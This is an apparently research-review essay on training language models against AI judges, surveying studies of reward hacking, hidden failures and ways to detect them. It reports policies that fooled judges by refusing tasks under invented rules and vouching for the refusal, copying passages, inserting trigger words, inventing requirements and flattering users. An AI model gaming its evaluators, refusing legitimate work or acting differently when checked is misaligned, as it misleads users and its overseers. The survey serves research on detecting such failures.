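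The final model had clearly not collapsed. It scored 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, and a system combining its informal reasoning with machine-checked proofs scored all 120 points on the 2025 Putnam mathematics competition. These results are weak evidence about the judge, because in mathematics the reward can come from checks. But they indicate that adding judge-trained specialists to the mix did not harm the model's mathematical ability.

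Writing is a better test because no program can check its quality. In internal comparisons, DeepSeek's largest model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro by 62.7% to 34.1% on everyday Chinese writing, and it won 77.5% of comparisons on creative writing quality. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 kept an advantage on the hardest prompts. *DeepSeek-V4* credits the new judge with "highly robust scoring", but a win over another company's model can't show how much the judge contributed. Human raters could measure this by comparing the writing specialist's work before and after the judge-based stage.

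### Why the errors might cost little

One proposed reason is that most of the gain comes early. According to the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their reinforcement learning runs, a policy has 85% of the peak gain after half the steps needed to reach the peak, and 61% after twice the steps needed. Stopping far too early therefore loses much less of the gain than stopping far too late.

The peak can come very soon, though. Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained policies on competition mathematics with a language model as judge, and tracked true accuracy using known answers. They found that accuracy "quickly peaks and then decreases" while the judge's reward continues to climb.

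Another argument is that a broadly competent judge's errors are rare and scattered. If the judge overrates one answer for its tone and another because it missed a plausible algebra mistake, no single trick works on every prompt, and what the model learns from different errors partly cancels out. The position bias of PaLM 2 XS fits this argument, and experiments that add random errors to the reward test it directly.

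But some judge errors are systematic. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy trained on AI feedback inherits the blind spots and linguistic biases of the model that supplied it. The reassuring phrases in Constitutional AI came from a single trick that apparently worked on most hostile prompts. In the Google experiment, summaries from policies trained on either kind of feedback often ended in extra periods or spaces, which Lee and colleagues thought might be reward hacking.

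Developers can also mix judged tasks with tasks that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining checked rewards for closed-form problems with rubric rewards for open-ended questions outperformed using either alone. A policy that bluffed on every task would lose reward on mathematics. Mixing offers less protection if the policy learns to tell the two kinds of task apart, because it can then bluff only on the judged ones.

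In *Over Optimization*, Lambert makes a related point in favor of judges, writing that training on preferences alone "also improves performance on domains such as mathematical reasoning and coding", even though the reward is still a proxy. But he considers over-optimization unavoidable in RLHF, so he is hardly an advocate of the optimistic view. His position may be typical of practitioners, who expect performance to decline and plan to stop training before it does.

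Part of that plan is to monitor the run. According to Lambert, researchers track the KL divergence closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. *AMARIS* (2026) describes automated monitoring, in which a language model checks individual answers from the run for signs of hacking, such as keyword stuffing from the rubric or padded length. The model then decides whether the rubric needs a "patch" to fix an error or an "upgrade" to raise the standard.

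Other safeguards come before the policy is trained. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several frontier models score the same sample answers, and the judge learns to reproduce their median score on each criterion. The median removes an error that only one model makes, though an error that most of them share would remain.

If a flaw gets past all this, developers can fix it in the next model. Several chat models in 2023 refused harmless requests because of a single alarming word. Lambert gives the example of a user who wanted to "kill" a Linux process. He blames the data and guidelines more than the training method. The accepted remedy was to change the training data, and he reports that such refusals have become less prominent.

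### Successful runs and abandoned ones

Most of the favorable evidence comes from runs that somebody chose to report. Developers release the models that turned out well, and engineers stop or fix many of the others. The public record might therefore look just as good even if judge errors were often harmful, as long as engineers usually caught the harm in time.

The published experiments contain several examples of such selection. Lee and colleagues chose each final policy from four high-reward checkpoints, using another language model's verdict and their own reading of a dozen examples. A program removed certain stray symbols from the ends of the summaries before human raters saw them. This was a sensible way to focus the raters on content, but it also hid a possible case of reward hacking from the people who supplied the gold measure. The team had also tried another dataset, and found no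 meaningful improvement from either AI or human feedback after correcting for length.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run in which Gemini 3 Flash graded a 4-billion-parameter policy on following complex instructions. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the fourth and fifth. Because the judge's own score fell, the decline looks more like unstable training than overoptimization. The reported model is the best of ten checkpoints on 81 validation prompts. If all ten were equally good and their errors were independent, luck alone would make the highest scorer look about 1.5 standard errors better than it was. On IFEval, a separate test that a program can check, the chosen model held steady or improved on eight of nine types of instruction.

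A defender of judge-based training can fairly reply that managed training is the only kind anyone proposes to do, and that needing management doesn't make it a bad idea. But this is a different claim from saying that the judge's errors are harmless, which would mean an engineer could leave the run alone. If the engineer has to catch the errors, safety depends on noticing the decline, which requires some measure other than the judge's score.

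Developers can check a judge against known answers in mathematics and against human comparisons of summaries. They may have no affordable second measure for an agent's million-token attempt at an open-ended task, which is where they most need a judge. Checks can fail even in ordinary conversation, as OpenAI found when it released an extremely flattering update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Engineers who look only for a dramatic breakdown will also miss many failures, because according to Wang and colleagues, reward hacking in large models "rarely looks like total task collapse".

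This objection applies less to the Google DeepMind experiments, because the researchers had known answers and reported what happened after the peak. In every setup they tried, a single policy trained directly on a judge's reward learned to hack the judge. This is strong evidence against the idea that a competent judge's errors are harmless however long the run. But selection can also work in the opposite direction, since researchers who study reward hacking have reason to choose tasks and judges that produce it. Judge errors may do much more harm in competition mathematics with a judge that is fairly easy to fool than in a commercial run with several safeguards.

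Developers may already hold much of the data that would settle the matter. A useful record would cover every run that used a judge's reward, including abandoned ones, with the judge's score and a gold score from people or known answers at fixed intervals, the reason the run ended, and any changes to the judge. The important number is the share of runs in which the gold score fell while the judge's score was still rising. A count of abandoned runs wouldn't be enough, because runs also fail through software bugs and unstable settings. If the gold score fell this way in 2 runs out of 50, judge errors would appear to do little harm at the amounts of training developers actually use. If it did so in 30, the good results would depend much more on engineers intervening.

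Runs that ended early would still not show what further training would have done. A developer could test this by continuing a sample of successful runs to several times their original length, with the same judge and no repairs. If gold reward stayed level, the judge's errors did little harm over that range. If it fell soon after the original stopping point, the model had been good mainly because training stopped in time.

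## The case that the failures are present but go unseen

Extending a successful run to see whether the gold reward stays level would show whether the policy eventually collapses only if the gold reward is accurate. On open-ended tasks, the gold reward is often another model's score. If that model overrates the same answers as the training judge, the gold reward will stay level while the policy learns to produce those answers and actual quality collapses.

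The invented judge from the first section can show how completely the failures can be hidden. Between t = 6.6 and t = 60, the share of correct answers fell from 95.8% to 11% as fooling answers took over. A second judge that gave fooling answers 0.9, the same as correct ones, would give the policy an average score of 0.90 at both points. If it instead caught half of the fooling answers, and so gave them 0.45 on average, the policy's score would fall from 0.88 to 0.50, which is where the untrained policy started. The second judge can therefore make many mistakes and still reveal the collapse, as long as they aren't the training judge's mistakes.

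### Rising scores for refusing the task

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Meta and Yale in which the gold judge and some of the training judges overrated the same answers. The experiment followed the 2022 design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold judge and smaller training judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in text before it scores an answer from 0 to 9.

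The training judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on up to about 164,000 of the gold judge's scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and these also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps. During training, they scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts with both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b.

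Most policies trained against judges that didn't reason eventually got a perfect 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. The team also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with that judge, and none prevented the fall.

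With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the problem seemed to go away. The training judge's scores again approached the maximum, but the gold scores kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The team then read 100 outputs from one of these policies, a trained Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently refused users' requests. It claimed that an invented rule forbade the request and added text endorsing the refusal as though someone had already reviewed it. When a user asked for a 350-word essay about habits worth changing, the policy declined, saying it wasn't allowed to write text. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b found nothing adversarial in this answer, and it gave the answer a 9.

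Liu and colleagues had seen policies try to manipulate judges in preliminary runs, so the judging instructions already included a warning about answers crafted to get a high score. Even after they rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, gpt-oss-120b still missed it.

The same policy did well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on the 250 creative-writing prompts. Among the listed models from other developers, only OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) scored higher, and DeepSeek-R1 was just behind (89.2%). On 500 harder, mostly technical prompts, the policy scored 39.1%, about the same as Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the harder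 ones. It had learned to invent requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and mark down the other answer.

The team varied the judges to find out which features kept the gold score rising. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 means a judge's scores always match gpt-oss-120b's and 0 means they match no better than chance.

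| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, but never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
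| 8B, medium reasoning (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better, but below long reasoning on average |
| 8B, long reasoning (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Keep rising |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge was nearly useless for predicting how training against it would turn out. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more than any other did, yet the gold judge still found failures in the policies trained with it. The 8B judge that had not been trained on the gold judge's reasoning and the 4B judge trained to imitate that reasoning had almost equal agreement, but the gold judge's scores for their policies moved in opposite directions during training.

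One plausible explanation is that a judge imitating the gold judge's full reasoning also picks up its weaknesses. A policy that learns to exploit those weaknesses in the copy can also exploit them in the original. If this is right, the gold scores kept rising because the two judges were so alike, and a less faithful copy would have made the hacking easier to detect.

The benchmark results are less general than they may look. The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, so a trick that works on both might not work on another company's judge. More importantly, only the automated evaluators missed this failure. Anyone who asked the model for an essay would have noticed that it refused to write one. A developer would release such a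 model by accident only if they relied entirely on judge scores and benchmarks.

### Copied passages and empty sentences

A less obvious failure can occur in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives documents with each question and answers from them. Developers often evaluate these systems with *reference-free* judges, which aren't given the correct answer and instead check, for instance, whether the documents support the answer's claims. An answer that copies a passage easily passes this check, even if the passage doesn't answer the question.

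Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained RAG models and then checked their answers against the known ones on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. Accuracy averaged 0.21, down from 0.51 before training. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (r = −0.74). Yet a reference-free judge would rate the copied outputs as highly faithful.

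This training used no AI judge. The reward came from easily computed measures of word overlap that stand in for the judges' criteria, so the experiment shows what such a judge would overlook, not what training against one would produce. The 0.21 figure also includes only answers that the policy itself states, and a user might still find the answer in the copied passage.

Some of the gaming did not reduce accuracy. Policies that repeated the question inside a tag were as accurate as before. When a policy stated its answer and then copied text, the answer was still there, but the user had more to read. However, an attempt to prevent gaming by penalizing bad formatting backfired. The policies copied at a rate of 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 when Nagori only cleaned up the outputs.

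The judges' output also showed some sign of the change. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used reference-free score, returned no result for 28% to 41% of answers from the heaviest copiers, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained models' answers to the same questions. The average leaves out unscored answers, so only someone who also counted them would see this reason to investigate.

In *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), the reward did come from a faithfulness score. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B's reward from 87.3 to 99.8, while its score against known answers fell from 35.2 to 0.5. The model had learned to write sentences like "A film was made", which are easy to support but give the user no useful information. A second automated score, apparently from a checker built on Google's T5 language model, also rose, from 83.0 to 99.8, so only the comparison with known answers revealed the collapse. This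 is the same hidden failure as in the invented example, but with real models.

Qwen3.5-9B learned a different shortcut, giving short, mostly copied answers. The copied share of its answers rose from 39% to 73%, their average length fell from 74 words to 14, and its score against known answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. A penalty on copying cut the copied share to 12%, but the model then refused to answer 65% of the time and its score fell further to 20.2. With a KL penalty, the score was much better, at 41.8, but still below the untrained model's, even though the reward had risen from 87.1 to 92.3.

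### When people approve too

Human evaluators can also miss failures. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues reported that ordinary RLHF made models better at convincing people their answers were right without making the answers right more often, so human evaluators approved more wrong answers after training than before. Wen and colleagues stressed that nobody had set out to make the models misleading.

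Other researchers later inspected the code, reran experiments, and argued in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans ..."* that much of the misleading behavior may have come from an unrealistic training setup. In the reading-comprehension task, the judge that supplied the reward didn't have enough information to tell whether an answer was correct, so the policy could raise its reward by sounding convincing but had little incentive to be right.

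If the critics are correct, the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people. It may still be relevant to AI judges, because a judge that reads only part of an agent's million-token attempt at a task also lacks information.

The best-documented case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

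According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, automated evaluations of the model's behavior generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. The only warning came from some expert testers, who thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

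The trial had a weakness that OpenAI's account doesn't mention. It measured the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in such a trial. The trial could therefore confirm that training had raised approval, but not that the model had become more useful.

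OpenAI doesn't say what part, if any, AI judges played in this reward, so the episode isn't proof that they caused the flattery. But it shows that a careful developer can collect several favorable measurements and still miss a failure that a few people sensed by talking to the model. The failure stayed hidden for only a few days after release, though. A chatbot's users notice a change of personality quickly, but they might take much longer to notice that its medical answers have become slightly less accurate.

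### Whether hidden failures can be found

Researchers uncovered all of these failures, which suggests that developers can find them too. And in some runs, a thorough search finds no failure. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and measured true accuracy with an answer key that the judge never saw. Over the 25,600 answers in a run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between the two stayed flat. This was a short run of 100 steps on checkable questions, with a policy of only 1.7 billion parameters, but it rules out the idea that judge-based training always hides a failure.

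One way to study detection is to plant a known flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus on an instruction-following dataset and a health dataset. Because they recorded the bonus separately, they could see when the policy began to exploit it.

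The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The timing depended on how often the rewarded feature appeared in good answers early in training. On the instruction data, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy took 478 steps to exploit the bonus for it. The favored words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the policy exploited the bonus for them by step 116. Apparently, the policy used these words more as its answers improved, until they were common enough for the bonus to drive further increases.

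A monitor would have to act quickly after that, because in five of the six runs the feature became at least 40% more prevalent within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the format bonus, probably because the small model had trouble producing the format. When asked directly, it produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features.

General benchmarks would have been an unreliable warning. The policy that learned to praise itself on the instruction data scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, down from 31.7 before training. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3. On Arena-Hard, however, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the model before training and 8.5 for the policy trained without the bonus.

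The damage was sometimes mild. On the health data, policies that exploited the bonuses for words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2 on HealthBench, below the 47.4 from clean training but still above the starting score of 42.8. However, a language model also grades HealthBench.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also built an agent that reads a training log, with the step, prompt, answer and score for each example, and tries to identify when hacking began. They can grade the agent because, with planted flaws, they know when the hacking started. The agent doesn't need to know the flaw in advance, but the experimenters must know it to check whether the agent is right. Passing the test would therefore show that the agent can find flaws similar to the ones they thought to plant.

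Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, instead change the answers and see how the judge reacts. In one set of versions, they change the format and keep the content, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs. In the other, they paraphrase or condense the content and keep the format. The test statistic is

format share = loss from changing format ÷ (loss from changing format + loss from changing content).

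In one of Akter and colleagues' examples, the score of a clear and well-organized summary fell by 0.08 when its format changed and by 0.15 when its content changed. Its format share is 0.35, below the preferred threshold of 0.6, so the method classifies it as a real improvement. The score of a repetitive answer full of headings fell by 0.31 when its format changed but rose by 0.12 when its content changed. The formula gives this answer a format share of 1.6, well over the threshold, although Akter and colleagues define the share as lying between 0 and 1.

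A detector built around this idea was tested on 1,200 pairs of answers, with three people deciding which cases were gaming. In the headline result, 74.2% of its alarms were correct and it caught 78.6% of the gaming, the same figures as for the best of the eight combinations of task and judge. In other combinations, the share of correct alarms was as low as 70.1% and the share of gaming caught was as low as 73.7%. In the training runs, the detector typically raised the alarm three checkpoints before people could notice a decline in quality.

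About 17% of the answers in this test were gamed. At the headline rates, the detector would catch 134 of the 171 gamed answers in a batch of 1,000 and raise about 47 false alarms. A hidden failure may be much rarer. Akter and colleagues report false alarms on 6.2% of honest answers, so if only 10 answers in 1,000 were gamed, the detector would catch about 8 and also flag 61 honest ones. An engineer could still review all 69 flagged answers, but nearly nine in ten would be fine.

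The method also requires a good deal of prior knowledge. Someone has to suspect a feature, such as format, and find a way to change it without changing the meaning. People also have to label examples to set the threshold. A test aimed at format would probably miss the trick that Liu and colleagues found, because turning bullet points into paragraphs would leave the text vouching for the refusal in place. Removing that text would expose the trick, but only a developer who already suspected it would think to do so.

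Another method requires an exact checker for comparison. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained policies against deliberately weakened checkers on a task where a program could check every step exactly. With one weakened checker, the reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 test episodes, because the policy had learned to pad its answers. An audit of the checker, plus a short pilot run, predicted which kind of hacking would follow. The audit used the exact program to measure how often the weakened checker picked the wrong answer and whether it tended to score too high or too low.

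*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a diagnostic that runs without a judge, using the probabilities the policy assigns to text. The diagnostic detected when a policy being trained with a weak judge had stopped improving, as measured by stronger reference judges.

A developer who stops training at the first correct sign of hacking can give up some real improvement. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes 42 runs on mathematics problems with known answers. In 33 of them, the chosen sign of hacking appeared before the ten-step stretch in which the policy's training answers were most accurate. But ignoring the sign could be much worse. In one setting with a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 59% to 94% over 150 steps while true accuracy fell from 33% to 21%.

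People can find a flaw by reading a random sample of outputs, without knowing in advance what to look for. If a trick appears in every output, as it did in the sample that Liu and colleagues inspected, reading one is enough. If it appears in 1% of outputs, someone who reads 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and needs to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. This assumes that the reader recognizes the problem, which is likely when the model refuses to write an essay and much less likely when the problem is an error deep in a long program. It also assumes that the model behaves the same way during the check, which may not be true of a reward-seeking model, one that acts on what it believes its grader rewards.

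Developers can also use two detection methods to estimate how many failures both have missed, as ecologists do to estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose one method finds 40 failures and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second method found half of the failures the first one found. If it also found half of all failures, there are about 60 in total, and about 10 remain unseen. This works only if the two methods miss failures independently. If both are language models with similar blind spots, they will tend to find the same failures, and the estimate of how many remain will be too low.

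## Whether judge errors are random or can be learned by the model

Much of the evidence that training tolerates judge errors comes from experiments with random errors, while much of the evidence for collapse involves errors that a policy can learn to cause. An error is random if it depends on nothing in the answer except its correctness. For example, if a judge reverses one in five verdicts at random, no style of writing makes an error more likely. An exploitable error depends on a feature that the policy can produce. If a judge accepts any answer that contains a certain word, the policy only has to learn to write that word to have its answers accepted.

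### What random errors do to training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect GRPO, the algorithm that compares each answer with the average for its prompt. Suppose the judge either accepts an answer, for a reward of 1, or rejects it, for a reward of 0. The share of correct answers it accepts is its true-positive rate (TPR), and the share of wrong answers it accepts is its false-positive rate (FPR). The outcome depends on the difference between them:

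J = TPR − FPR.

A perfect judge has J = 1, and a judge that guesses has J = 0. J is negative if the judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones.

If a share p of the policy's answers to a prompt are wrong, the average reward is (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR, which equals TPR − pJ. Correct answers therefore score pJ above the average, and wrong answers score (1 − p)J below it. GRPO divides these differences by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards, so the gap between correct and wrong answers becomes J/σ. The effect on the policy is

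rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is proportional to the size of the training steps. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because training needs both correct and wrong answers to compare, and the other because probabilities close to 0 or 1 move slowly. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong answers shrinks or grows.

Suppose half the answers are wrong, and let J be the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.7. On average, correct answers then score 0.35 above the overall mean and wrong ones 0.35 below it, so the policy improves. If the judge accepts 50% of both, J is 0 and the policy drifts. If it accepts 50% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.1 and training favors the wrong answers.

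Rad and colleagues tested these three cases and several others by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing the test verdicts. The table shows the share of new problems the policy solved on its first attempt after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Before training, it solved 12.8%.

| J | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
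| 1 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The two judges with J = 0.3 gave different results, and σ may explain why. With 12.8% of answers correct, σ is about 0.19 for the judge that accepts no wrong answers and 0.44 for the one that accepts 70% of them. The formula predicts that the policy will initially learn more than twice as fast with the stricter judge.

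According to the theory, as long as J is positive, it affects only the speed of learning, and the policy eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect judge. At J = 0.5, this takes roughly twice as many steps. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the policy settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a lower J leaves more wrong answers at that point.

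The theory assumes fixed error rates when it is extended from one training step to the whole run. The formula gives the direction of learning at a given moment, so accuracy keeps rising only if J stays positive. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates can drift but kept them fixed in their experiments. Their model also gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance. If a judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer more often than others, training favors those kinds, so FPR rises and J falls. For the invented judge in the first section, J falls from 0.78 to −0.1 as fooling answers take over.

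J can also fall just because the policy becomes more capable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, cites a test of a judge that had no answer key. The judge rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

### Random verdicts and wrong answer keys

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short Python programs, which they scored with unit tests. In the main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for the whole group of answers to a prompt. Without these errors, the model's average score was 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. Plesner and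 colleagues warn that the true losses could be larger, since they used only 90 validation problems and three to six runs per setting.

Reversing a share r of the verdicts gives J = 1 − 2r, so J is still 0.6 when r is 20% and reaches zero at 50%. But two sets of random errors with the same J can have different effects. With errors in 10% of whole groups, the final score was 0.883, compared with 0.884 without errors. With errors in 10% of individual answers it was 0.863, and with errors in 10% of individual test results it was 0.852. A reversed group pushes the policy in the wrong direction, but the other groups outweigh it. Independent errors can also scramble the ranking within each group. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors every time a prompt came up, so, as they note, their experiments don't model a judge's persistent blind spots.

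Models also differ in how much random error they tolerate. In an experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, reversing the rewards on 40% of questions cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that error rate (J = 0.4).

An error in the answer key is different because it stays attached to the same question. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced correct labels with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% wrong labels, most of the seven combinations of model and subject performed about as well as with clean labels. Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models in those subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half the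 labels were wrong.

Llama's training reward on mathematics rose at almost the same rate no matter how many labels were wrong, which suggests the model was memorizing answers. Rahman and colleagues then gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, after which it improved even when 70% of the labels were wrong.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that earlier experiments made training look too robust to wrong labels. They checked a mathematics dataset that other researchers had treated as 100% wrong and found that at least 16% of its labels were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and some labels gave the right answer in an unexpected form. Zhu and Kang removed the correct labels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 8.5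 to 10 points lower than when trained on correct labels, and no higher than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average drop in score grew steadily, from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%.

Training on real mistakes led to similar losses. In a sample of 600 questions from a dataset used to train models to write database queries, 62% needed correction. Five models trained on the corrected sample scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the original.

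Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies used different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors on each pass, so a question whose verdict was reversed on one pass usually got the correct verdict on the next. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer on every pass. Zhu and Kang argue that random reversals are a poor model of practice, where a program that judges answers usually gives the same answer the same verdict.

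Rahman and colleagues used the same kind of error as Zhu and Kang, and the two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. Rahman and colleagues would call a loss of 1.5 points "close" to clean training, while Zhu and Kang would treat it as evidence against any safe threshold. A policy that keeps improving with 70% wrong labels may still end up several points below one trained on clean labels. And if some of the labels that Rahman and colleagues counted as wrong were correct, as in the older dataset, their results overstate how well training tolerates wrong labels.

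A wrong label rewards a wrong answer only if the policy sometimes gives that answer. Otherwise, every attempt at the question scores zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two cases on 800 mathematics problems. When 90% of the labels were wrong answers that the policy would never produce, Qwen3-4B-Base still rose from 24.8% to 36.2% on six mathematics benchmarks, but it fell to 21.7% when the wrong labels came from the policy's own answers. With 50% wrong labels, the scores were much closer, at 36.1% and 35.5% respectively.

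At that 50% level, Yang and colleagues also found that accuracy on the mislabeled problems at first rose about as fast as on the correctly labeled ones. They attribute this to skills carried over from the correctly labeled problems. This carryover may be why wrong labels usually cause a gradual loss of accuracy, since each wrong label rewards a different mistake and the model can't learn a single habit that earns reward on all of them.

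### Errors that a policy can cause

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and exploitable errors on the same task. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker with deliberately added errors. The table shows each model's accuracy after training. Before training, it was 20.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.2% for OLMo3-7B.

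| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

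With the "Certainly" error, the policies learned to begin with that word and then do mostly correct arithmetic. Soon the checker accepted everything they wrote, so right and wrong answers earned the same reward and accuracy stopped improving. With the "python" error, the policies learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result.

The checker never rejected a correct answer in the "python" runs, so J never fell below zero. The theory of random errors would therefore predict steady improvement. The reweighting formula from the first section doesn't predict a collapse either, because correct answers and answers containing "python" both score 1, so their ratio should stay the same.

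One explanation is that training a neural network on one answer also changes the probability of others. The policy can easily learn to write code on every problem, but getting the arithmetic right takes a different calculation each time. Early in training, ordinary worked solutions earned a reward only about one time in five, while answers containing "python" always earned one.

A trick for fooling the judge is less dangerous if it sometimes fails. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the policies didn't exploit the error. When the checker accepted them 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps. Solving problems normally can earn more reward than a trick that sometimes fails, but not more than one that always works.

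Rejecting correct answers did much less damage, even when a checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant almost all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

False rejections by a language model judge may be more harmful than those by a program. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that the judge errors that generalize to the trained model are false rejections with a consistent pattern. Even if a judge is only more likely to reject one kind of correct answer, the trained model may learn to refuse all questions that call for such answers.

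Rahman and colleagues tested two rewards that depend entirely on the policy's own behavior and need no answer key. *Majority voting* rewards an answer for matching the most common answer among the policy's own attempts, and *self-certainty* rewards the policy for confidence. A policy can earn the first by always giving the same answer and the second by becoming overconfident, even if its answers are wrong. Under long training, self-certainty led to collapse in every setting, and majority voting helped only models specialized in mathematics. With majority voting, a general Qwen model trained on science improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps as its answers converged on a single output.

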